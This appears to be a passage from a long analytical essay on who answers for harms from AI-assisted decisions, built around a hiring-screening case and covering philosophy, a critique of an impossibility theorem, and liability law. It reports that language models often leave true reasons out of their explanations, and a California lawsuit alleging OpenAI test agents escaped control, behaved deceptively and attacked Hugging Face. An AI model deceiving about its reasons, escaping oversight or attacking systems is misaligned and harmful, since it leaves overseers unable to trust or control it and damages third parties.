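Baum and colleagues reply to a related objection from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Following earlier work by their co-author Maximilian Kiener, they distinguish this from the earlier opportunity to take precautions. Someone whose role obliges them to guard against a type of harm has had that earlier opportunity, even if they could not foresee the particular harm. Such a person therefore owes the people affected a justification, an excuse or an apology, even if they did nothing wrong.

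This reply works well for the manager who bought the screening tool, because the manager could have asked the vendor what it penalised and refused to buy it without an answer. It does not work for a recruiter who joined later and had no say in the tool, the cut-off or the quota. Elden's argument therefore largely holds for the recruiter, and the people who designed the recruiter's job should be asked for an answer instead.

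The argument is therefore against a particular way of using human review. A recruiter who gets a truthful explanation of each score and has the authority to reverse it satisfies Elden's conditions. It is hard to ensure that the explanation includes the reason that actually produced the score, since language models often leave it out of their written reasons. A recruiter who reads such reasons may be worse off than one who sees only a score, because the recruiter with only a score at least knows that something is missing.

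### A theorem about feedback loops

The most ambitious argument is mathematical. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, which is meant to show that once AI agents are sufficiently autonomous, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four reasonable conditions, and that extra oversight, transparency or audits cannot help.

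The theorem applies only where humans and AI agents form a feedback loop. In the hiring case so far, there is no loop because the tool sends scores to the recruiter and gets nothing back. Suppose instead that an AI agent searches for candidates, a second system ranks them, and a recruiter's choices determine whom the agent looks for next. After many rounds, the shortlists contain nobody who has taken time out to care for a child, although the recruiter did not intend to exclude such people and neither system was designed to.

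Tibebu and Shemtaga give each participant *i* a share of responsibility for such an outcome, ρᵢ. They write CEᵢ for the participant's causal effect on the outcome and κᵢ for the probability with which the participant could have predicted it, given what they did and knew. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only participants who affected the outcome can be responsible for it | ρᵢ > 0 only if CEᵢ > 0 |
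| Foreseeability | A participant's share cannot exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant's share reaches some minimum, τ | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some i, where τ > 0 |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ = 1 |

In this model, autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that an AI agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the proportion of the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that remains after taking the supervisor's beliefs into account. If both are 0.9, the agent's autonomy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

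Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can predict its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Whatever a participant does comes back to them through an agent that acts partly on private beliefs. This limits the AI agents as well, since each depends on the others' responses. The rest takes three lines:

each participant's share: ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ ≤ 1 − Λ

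all n shares together: ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ ≤ n(1 − Λ)

for the shares to reach 1: n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, so Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

Participants outside the loop cannot make up any shortfall, because Attributability gives them a share of zero. The axioms therefore contradict one another if Λ is above 1 − 1/n, even without Non-vacuity.

With three participants, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If autonomy is 0.8, each participant can have a share of at most 0.2. Together they can have at most 0.6 of the responsibility, so at least 0.4 belongs to nobody.

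None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three examples, as first described, crosses its threshold. A hospital system has an autonomy of 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both in loops of three, while a system for drafting government policy has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga had to raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.7 to produce a gap, which was a tenth of the responsibility. They chose all these figures for illustration rather than measuring them in real systems.

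### Problems with the proof

Transparency and human review can lower an AI agent's autonomy, which the theorem holds fixed. Take the agent with an autonomy of 0.81, in a loop of three whose other AI agent is more autonomous. If the first agent shares enough of its beliefs with its supervisor to lower its epistemic autonomy from 0.9 to 0.7, its autonomy falls to 0.63. The shares can then add up to 3 × 0.37 = 1.11, which is more than enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this effect, but count it as a reduction in autonomy and not as a success for transparency. Their claim that transparency cannot help at a fixed level of autonomy is true, but it gives no credit to transparency for lowering that level.

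Human approval lowers executive autonomy by definition, which exposes a weakness in the measure. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from past approvals and rejections. By that method, a recruiter who approves 97 per cent of a tool's recommendations lowers the tool's executive autonomy to 0.03, even without ever opening a file. The theorem would then imply that there is no gap in the situation that most worries critics of human review.

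The proof also contains a mistake about prediction. Its premise is that a participant has at most a fraction 1 − Λ of the information needed to settle the outcome, and its conclusion is that the participant can predict the outcome with a probability of at most 1 − Λ. But anyone can predict an outcome that nearly always happens. If the recruiter knows that nine shortlists in ten exclude returning parents, they can predict the next one with a probability of 0.9 without knowing anything about the agents' current beliefs. With an autonomy of 0.8, the theorem would limit this probability to 0.2.

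An appendix to *The Accountability Horizon* gives a formula for pairs of agents that includes how often the outcome happens anyway, but the main proof omits this term. With the term restored, three participants who all know the rate could each take a share of responsibility of up to 0.9, so none need be left unassigned. The same is true in a loop of three for any outcome that everyone knows happens at least a third of the time.

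The limit on foresight does matter for rare outcomes, but it causes the same problem without AI. A driver who runs a red light may have a one in twenty chance of hitting somebody. If the driver does hit a pedestrian who was crossing carefully, then under Foreseeability the driver bears at most a twentieth of the responsibility, and nobody bears the rest. Hardly anyone would accept that. People are responsible for harm if they could foresee a serious risk of it and had no good reason to take that risk, even when the harm was unlikely. Königs made the same point about an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without considering the dangers.

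The model also distributes the shares oddly, assigning them to AI systems as well as people. In the hospital example, the loop consists of a physician and two AI systems, and the physician's share is at most 0.825. The AI systems must therefore carry at least 0.175 of the responsibility, although on Porter and colleagues' account an AI system cannot bear any. The proof assigns no share to people outside the loop, on the ground that their actions do not affect what happens inside it. In hiring, this would leave out the vendor that built the search agent and the manager who connected it to the recruiter's choices, even though there would have been no loop without them.

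The result is even stranger for longer loops. With an autonomy of 0.8, three participants can take at most 0.6 of the responsibility, but six can take up to 1.2, so the employer could close the gap by passing each decision through three more participants. Experience with large bureaucracies gives reason to doubt this.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated the unassigned share from the theorem's own formula, so the test could show only that their program did the arithmetic correctly. They describe the test as a check of internal consistency.

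Even without the proof, an agent that knows only what its supervisor knows and acts only with approval saves little work, so an employer that wants the supervisor to have full control must give up some of what it bought the agent for. Tibebu and Shemtaga are also right to be suspicious of feedback loops. They recommend that AI agents not adapt to human reviewers' responses during a round of decisions. An employer could follow this by letting its search agent learn only between hiring rounds and testing the new version before using it.

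### Responsibility is not a pie

Completeness rests on the assumption that each outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility. Baum and colleagues reject this, writing that "responsibility is not a pie", a point they take from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. If an AI agent does harm, the person who set its limits and the company that built it may each be fully answerable, and holding one responsible does not reduce the other's responsibility.

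The hiring case supports them. Suppose an investigator finds that the vendor never tested how its tool treats career breaks, then learns a month later that the employer had ignored a warning about them. The employer's failure does not reduce the vendor's, because how much each party must answer for depends on what that party did, knew and could have done.

Compensation is different because the applicant lost a definite amount, and the payments have to add up to it. When a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla, the shares had to total 100 per cent. Completeness is a sensible condition for such tasks. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by appealing to joint and several liability, under which each defendant can owe the whole sum. But that rule fits overlapping shares better than shares that add up to one.

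Giving up Completeness removes the contradiction, but it doesn't support the view that anyone is fully answerable. In the loop of three, Foreseeability would still limit each participant to 0.2. Baum and colleagues can assign more answerability than that because they require only the earlier opportunity to take precautions, not the ability to predict the outcome.

Their account has two limits. First, they developed it for one person supervising one or more agents, and they leave out cases in which several people share the supervision or agents negotiate with one another, which are close to the cases the theorem is about. Second, if several parties are fully answerable, each can tell the applicant to ask one of the others first. Baum and colleagues call this a problem of governance, because someone has to decide the order in which the parties must answer. In hiring, the employer is the obvious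 one to start with, since the applicant knows who it is and it has a contract with the vendor.

### One person with the last word

A more robust theorem, from older work on committees, helps explain why human review is so attractive. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees define a *responsibility void* as an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Responsibility is *fragmented* if different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They prove that, in a large class of situations, if no single person can force the outcome, a procedure can avoid voids only by allowing fragmentation.

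They illustrate fragmentation with a committee choosing an economist. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied three ways, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped cause the tie and could have made a social choice theorist less likely to win by voting for Charlie. That member is therefore responsible for the choice of a social choice theorist, but not for the choice of a man. Charlie's supporter is responsible for the choice of a man but not of a social choice theorist, and only the chair is responsible for both.

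Heilbrunn writes that nobody in a hiring process can account for the decision as a whole, which is a complaint about fragmentation. But the members of Braham and van Hees's committee also answer for different things, and that committee has no AI system. In the hiring case, the vendor can answer for the penalty, the manager for the cut-off and the recruiter for not reading the file. The applicant has to ask three people, which is inconvenient but far better than having nobody who can answer.

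The alternative is to give one person the last word. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved that when everyone has perfect information, every outcome has someone responsible for it if and only if the procedure is an "elected dictatorship", in which the participants choose one person who then decides alone. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they reached a similar result about procedures that avoid spreading responsibility over several people. When such a procedure involves only two people, one of them must decide alone.

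A recruiter who can reverse any score without asking anyone is a dictator in this technical sense, because the recruiter can accept or reject the applicant whatever the tool recommends. Putting a human in the loop would therefore seem to solve the problem if the recruiter had the relevant knowledge. Braham and van Hees assume that everyone involved has it, but the recruiter does not know about the penalty for career breaks. Naumov and Tao found that with imperfect information, procedures without gaps no longer match elected dictatorships exactly. This is another form of Elden's complaint, since the recruiter has the required power without the knowledge.

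### When one tool weakens another

Employers still have a practical reason to give the recruiter the final decision, because this can help them avoid both the GDPR's right to an explanation and New York City's audit requirement, even if the recruiter approves nearly everything.

A log of approvals can then protect the employer while exposing the recruiter to blame. Each entry shows that a person confirmed the rejection, which is the evidence the employer needs to show that the decision was not fully automated. If the entry names the recruiter but does not mention the quota or the lack of an explanation, anyone who reads it later will conclude that the company acted carefully and blame the recruiter for being careless.

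Baum and colleagues use the term "oversight theatre" for documents and inspections that satisfy a regulator without changing what a system does. They accept that their own proposal, in which a supervisor writes an agenda for an AI agent and revises it regularly, could also become oversight theatre. They argue only that it would make the pretence easier to spot, because an inspector can compare the agenda with what the agent did.

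Audits and human review can also weaken each other. Suppose an audit lets the vendor remove half of a tool's errors, and recruiters who know they are the last check catch three in ten of the rest. Of every 100 errors the tool would have made, 35 still reach applicants. If the audit certificate makes the recruiters relax and they catch only one in ten, 45 reach them. The audit is still worth having, since 70 errors would get through without it. But the recruiters trust the auditor to have found the problems, while the auditor may have accepted a minor fault because recruiters review every score.

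These conflicts come from how laws and employers combine the tools, so they can be fixed, unlike the supposed impossibility. Article 86 of the AI Act already gives people a right to an explanation whether or not a human approved the decision. New York could require an audit of any tool whose scores recruiters see before they decide. An employer that logs the recruiter's name beside each rejection could add the names of the managers who set the cut-off and the quota to the same entry.

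## Legal rules that assign responsibility without proof of individual fault

Adding the managers' names to the log would tell the applicant whom to ask, but to win compensation the applicant might still have to prove that one of them was careless. Critics who think oversight, transparency and audits are not enough often want the law to specify in advance who is liable for a harmful decision. The applicant could then claim compensation directly from that party, which could later dispute with the others who was at fault.

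### Four kinds of liability

Under the law of *negligence*, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A vendor that never tested its tool looks careless, and so does a recruiter who approved a queue of files unread. But the applicant lost only wages, and English and American courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship. A claim against the vendor would probably fail for much the same reason as the investor's claim against the auditors in *Caparo*.

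Under *strict liability*, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm and, for a product, that it was defective. The rule mostly applies to physical dangers such as explosives, wild animals and faulty goods, so it suits a claim by a patient with a radiation burn better than one by a rejected applicant.

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work. If the recruiter broke the law by approving the rejection, the employer has to pay even if no manager did anything wrong. The rule does not apply if the recruiter did nothing unlawful. It also does not cover the screening tool, which is not an employee, or usually independent contractors such as the vendor.

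*Joint and several liability* determines how much each wrongdoer owes. Suppose a court awards the applicant £10,000 and finds the vendor 70 per cent responsible and the employer 30 per cent. Under this rule the applicant can collect the whole £10,000 from the employer, which then has to recover £7,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the employer bears the loss. If each party owed only its own share, as Tesla did under the Florida verdict, the applicant could collect only £3,000 from the employer.

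The applicant's best chance is probably discrimination law. In the United States and Europe, an employer can break the law by using a rule that disadvantages one group, even unintentionally, unless it can justify the rule. American lawyers call this *disparate impact* and European lawyers call it *indirect discrimination*. A woman who took two years off to care for a child could argue that a penalty for career breaks falls mainly on women. A man who spent the same two years travelling would have no such claim, even though the tool's assessment of him was just as wrong.

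### The EU's new rules on defective products

The most important new strict liability rules for AI are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 4 counts software as a product, so a company that sells an AI system is liable for its defects in the same way as a company that sells physical goods. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

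As Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains, claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This is hard when the maker has all the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can therefore ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

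- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered
- the product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 has a further presumption for cases that are too technical for the claimant to prove, but the claimant must still show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes this as a presumption of causation whenever an AI system's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which omits the requirement to show likelihood.

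These rules make records more valuable. Suppose a hospital's AI system misreads a scan and the patient dies of a tumour that a biopsy would have found. The family can ask for the logs, the model version and the test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the system was defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise. A maker with good logs might be able to show that the hospital had entered the wrong scan.

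None of this helps the job applicant, because Article 6 limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It also excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The preamble lists purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination as examples of harms that do not trigger liability under the directive. An applicant who became clinically depressed after the rejection could try to claim, but would have to persuade a court that an unfair score makes software unsafe.

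In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered such cases. It would have helped people who sued over harm from AI under ordinary fault-based rules, and the Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, treat the withdrawal and the delay to the AI Act as part of a wider retreat from regulation.

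The applicant therefore has to rely on equality law. EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but the applicant may be unable to find them. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a software developer. The Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave her no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count against it.

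### No defence that the AI acted alone

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, warned that developers and deployers might use this argument to escape responsibility. Medsker and Virmani similarly argue that the word "autonomous" seems to explain a failure, even though people chose the system's training, permissions and uses.

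Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim. For negligence, that means a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and blame someone else involved.

The vendor cannot argue in a Californian court that its tool is to blame because it learned by itself to penalise career breaks, but it can still argue, much as Matthias did, that it could not have foreseen the penalty. That argument could restore much of the barred excuse. The court would then have to consider what the vendor should have tested for, and a vendor that trained its tool on past hiring would have a weak case.

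### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, is the case most like the hiring example. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

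US discrimination laws mainly bind employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning someone who acts on its behalf. In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, she wrote, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty.

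Under this theory, unlike vicarious liability, the vendor would be liable for its own part in the screening. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes Lin as writing that employers cannot avoid liability for discrimination by delegating functions like hiring to a third party. An applicant could therefore sue the vendor, the employer or both.

Many vendors, like the one in the hiring example, only recommend rejections and leave the decision to a recruiter. Chang argues that such a vendor is an agent if recruiters "functionally rubber-stamp" its recommendations, but not if they treat the score as one input among several. This test is the American counterpart of the SCHUFA ruling, and a court would again need more than an approval rate to tell rubber-stamping from justified agreement. Logs of how long recruiters spent on each file would help, but planting errors in the recommendations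 to see whether recruiters catch them would help more.

The court has not decided whether Workday was anyone's agent or whether its software discriminated. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to split up this group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also said there was no evidence that its AI features had scored most of the people who joined. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

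Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway, and a tool could considerably reduce someone's chances without making their list of rejections look different. Still, it shows why the plaintiffs need data on many applicants, including successful ones.

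The plaintiffs suing Workday have had trouble getting evidence. On 29 May 2026, a California federal court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because under its contracts the employers own that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The court also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.

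The second ruling weakens audits as proof of what a company knew. A vendor whose lawyers run its tests may be able to keep a bad result out of court. Companies may test more honestly if privilege keeps the results confidential, but a legislature that wants to use audits as proof of knowledge would have to require a version that claimants can see.

FMG Law reports that in June 2026 the court let some disability claims go ahead on the allegation that Workday's technology may rely on indicators such as employment gaps, which can correlate with illness or disability. The plaintiffs still have to prove that it does. If they succeed, an applicant who took two years off because of cancer could have a claim against a vendor even if the vendor never asked about health.

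### How much care is reasonable

Even under rules that do not require fault, courts often return to what a careful organisation would have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this, on which Htin bases an analysis of human oversight. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

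B < P × L

When a precaution prevents only some of the harm, P must be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose 2 per cent of the tool's low scores are mistakes, each mistaken rejection costs the applicant £4,000 in lost earnings, and recruiters cost £30 an hour. Testing how the tool treats career breaks would cost the vendor £10,000, or 10p for each of the 100,000 low scores the tool produces in a year.

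| Precaution | Cost per low score (B) | Expected loss prevented (P × L) |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter glances at the score for 30 seconds and catches one mistake in 1,000 | £0.25 | 0.02 × 0.001 × £4,000 = £0.08 |
| The recruiter reads the file for ten minutes and catches half of the mistakes | £5 | 0.02 × 0.5 × £4,000 = £40 |
| The vendor tests for career breaks and removes a quarter of the mistakes | £0.10 | 0.02 × 0.25 × £4,000 = £20 |

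On these figures, the quick glance costs more than it saves, so an employer could hardly present it as reasonable care. Reading the file and testing the tool are each well worth the cost, even when both are done. After the vendor's test, 1.5 per cent of low scores are still mistakes, and reading the files prevents another £30 of loss for £5. The employer therefore could not use the vendor's audit as an excuse for not reading the files.

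An audit estimates how often the AI tool makes mistakes, logs show how long recruiters spent on each file, and a record of the explanations on their screens shows whether they could have caught its mistakes. Htin warns that without this evidence, courts may assume that somebody was careless because an accident happened.

Htin also points out that the formula can fail when applied to human review. If a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, doctors can't check it however hard they try. Htin would therefore place more of the burden on the developer, which can usually prevent harm more cheaply. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The victim would not have to explain a neural network, but the developer of a bad product might escape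 liability by producing the right paperwork. Courts could reduce that risk by treating compliance as evidence of care that a claimant can rebut.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued two OpenAI organisations over the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The case will test what an AI company should have foreseen. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It names no employee, but leaves room to add defendants later.

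California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, deliberately left out or removed safeguards during tests, and used a test environment with exploitable flaws. It also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

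The earlier warning signs are the most important of these allegations. California does not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on this particular company, just as a careless driver can be liable without knowing whom they would hit. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret, because only the incidents before July could have warned of the attack.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. The first point may be a fair complaint about whom California chose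 to sue, but it is a risky argument about foreseeability, because OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that every lab has identified. The later improvements do not settle whether its precautions in July were adequate.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. California also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law. Even if the court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as a violation, the penalties would total only $1.75 million per defendant, so the orders would probably matter more.

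Florida has gone further in a separate case about harm from ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state filed the case in June and that its claims include negligence and strict liability. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". Florida will have to show what Altman personally did, which is difficult in a company where many people share each decision.

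### Naming a manager in advance

The United Kingdom tried to solve this problem in banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to connect senior bankers with their banks' failures. Since 2016, banks have had to give the regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. The scheme later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, a regulator can punish a senior manager for a firm's failure if it proves that the person was a senior manager at the time, that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in question, and that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. The government originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this reversal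 of the burden of proof before the scheme began.

The scheme therefore still requires individual fault, but it settles in advance whom to investigate. If a similar law covered hiring, the employer would have to name someone, perhaps the head of recruitment, as responsible for automated screening. After a mistaken rejection, that person could not claim that screening was somebody else's job, but could still defend themselves by showing that they had demanded an audit, acted on its findings and given recruiters time to read applicants' files.

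Regulators have seldom fined senior managers. In the first prominent case, in 2018, Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Because this was his own act, regulators did not need a statement of responsibilities to connect him with it. A more relevant case came in 2023, when the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts properly. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised its main supplier. It relied on a conduct rule for senior managers, not on the four-part test.

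TSB itself had to pay £48.65 million. Abarca's fine was much smaller, but his case shows that a regulator can hold an individual responsible for trusting a vendor too readily, which the manager who bought the screening tool may have done. The small number of fines could mean that the threat makes managers careful or that personal fault remains hard to prove, and the fines alone don't show which.

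### Money, blame and an answer

Strict liability can make a company pay for harm without anyone asking whether an individual did wrong, so people may be left with nobody to blame. This can widen what the philosopher John Danaher called a *retribution gap* in 2016. He argued that people who suffer a wrong want to find someone who deserves punishment for it, and that as machines cause more harm, there will be more cases in which nobody does. A machine is not a suitable target for punishment, and its makers may have done nothing to deserve it. Danaher feared that people would then look for scapegoats or lose respect for the law, though he also saw an opportunity to rely less on retribution.

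Others object that liability will deter useful systems. Htin cites the concern that strict liability acts as a tax on innovation and could stifle open-source development. Chang replies that staffing agencies have faced liability as agents for decades without collapsing. In the example above, the tool still causes an expected £30 of loss for each low score after the employer takes both worthwhile precautions. Negligence does not make the employer pay for that remaining loss, so if the tool saves the employer £20, the employer will keep it. Under strict liability, the employer would have to pay for the loss and would drop the tool. Dropping it would be right if recruiters working alone made fewer mistakes. If they made just as many and nobody had to pay for those, strict liability would push employers towards a process that was no fairer and cost more.

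Companies can also insure against liability or pass the cost on by contract. Chang notes that Workday negotiates with its customers over who bears legal costs, and thinks this is how the system should work. The applicant gets the same money either way. But an employer that pays the same premium however it treats applicants has little reason to give recruiters more time. Htin expects insurers to prevent this by charging careful companies less, which requires evidence of how careful they are. UK regulators do not let financial firms insure against regulatory penalties or pay them on a manager's behalf.

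Maximilian Kiener uses the term *strict moral answerability* for the duty to account to the people affected for a harm, even without being at fault. Baum and colleagues defend this duty, which no insurer can take over. The employer's insurer could pay the applicant's lost wages, but it could not explain why the employer bought the tool, what the employer knew about career breaks, or why the recruiters had so little time.

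This reply only partly answers Danaher, because someone who wants to see a wrongdoer suffer may not be satisfied with an explanation. It offers something to people who mainly want to know what happened and to hear somebody acknowledge it. But the law seldom enforces that duty, and a company can often avoid it by settling, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family.
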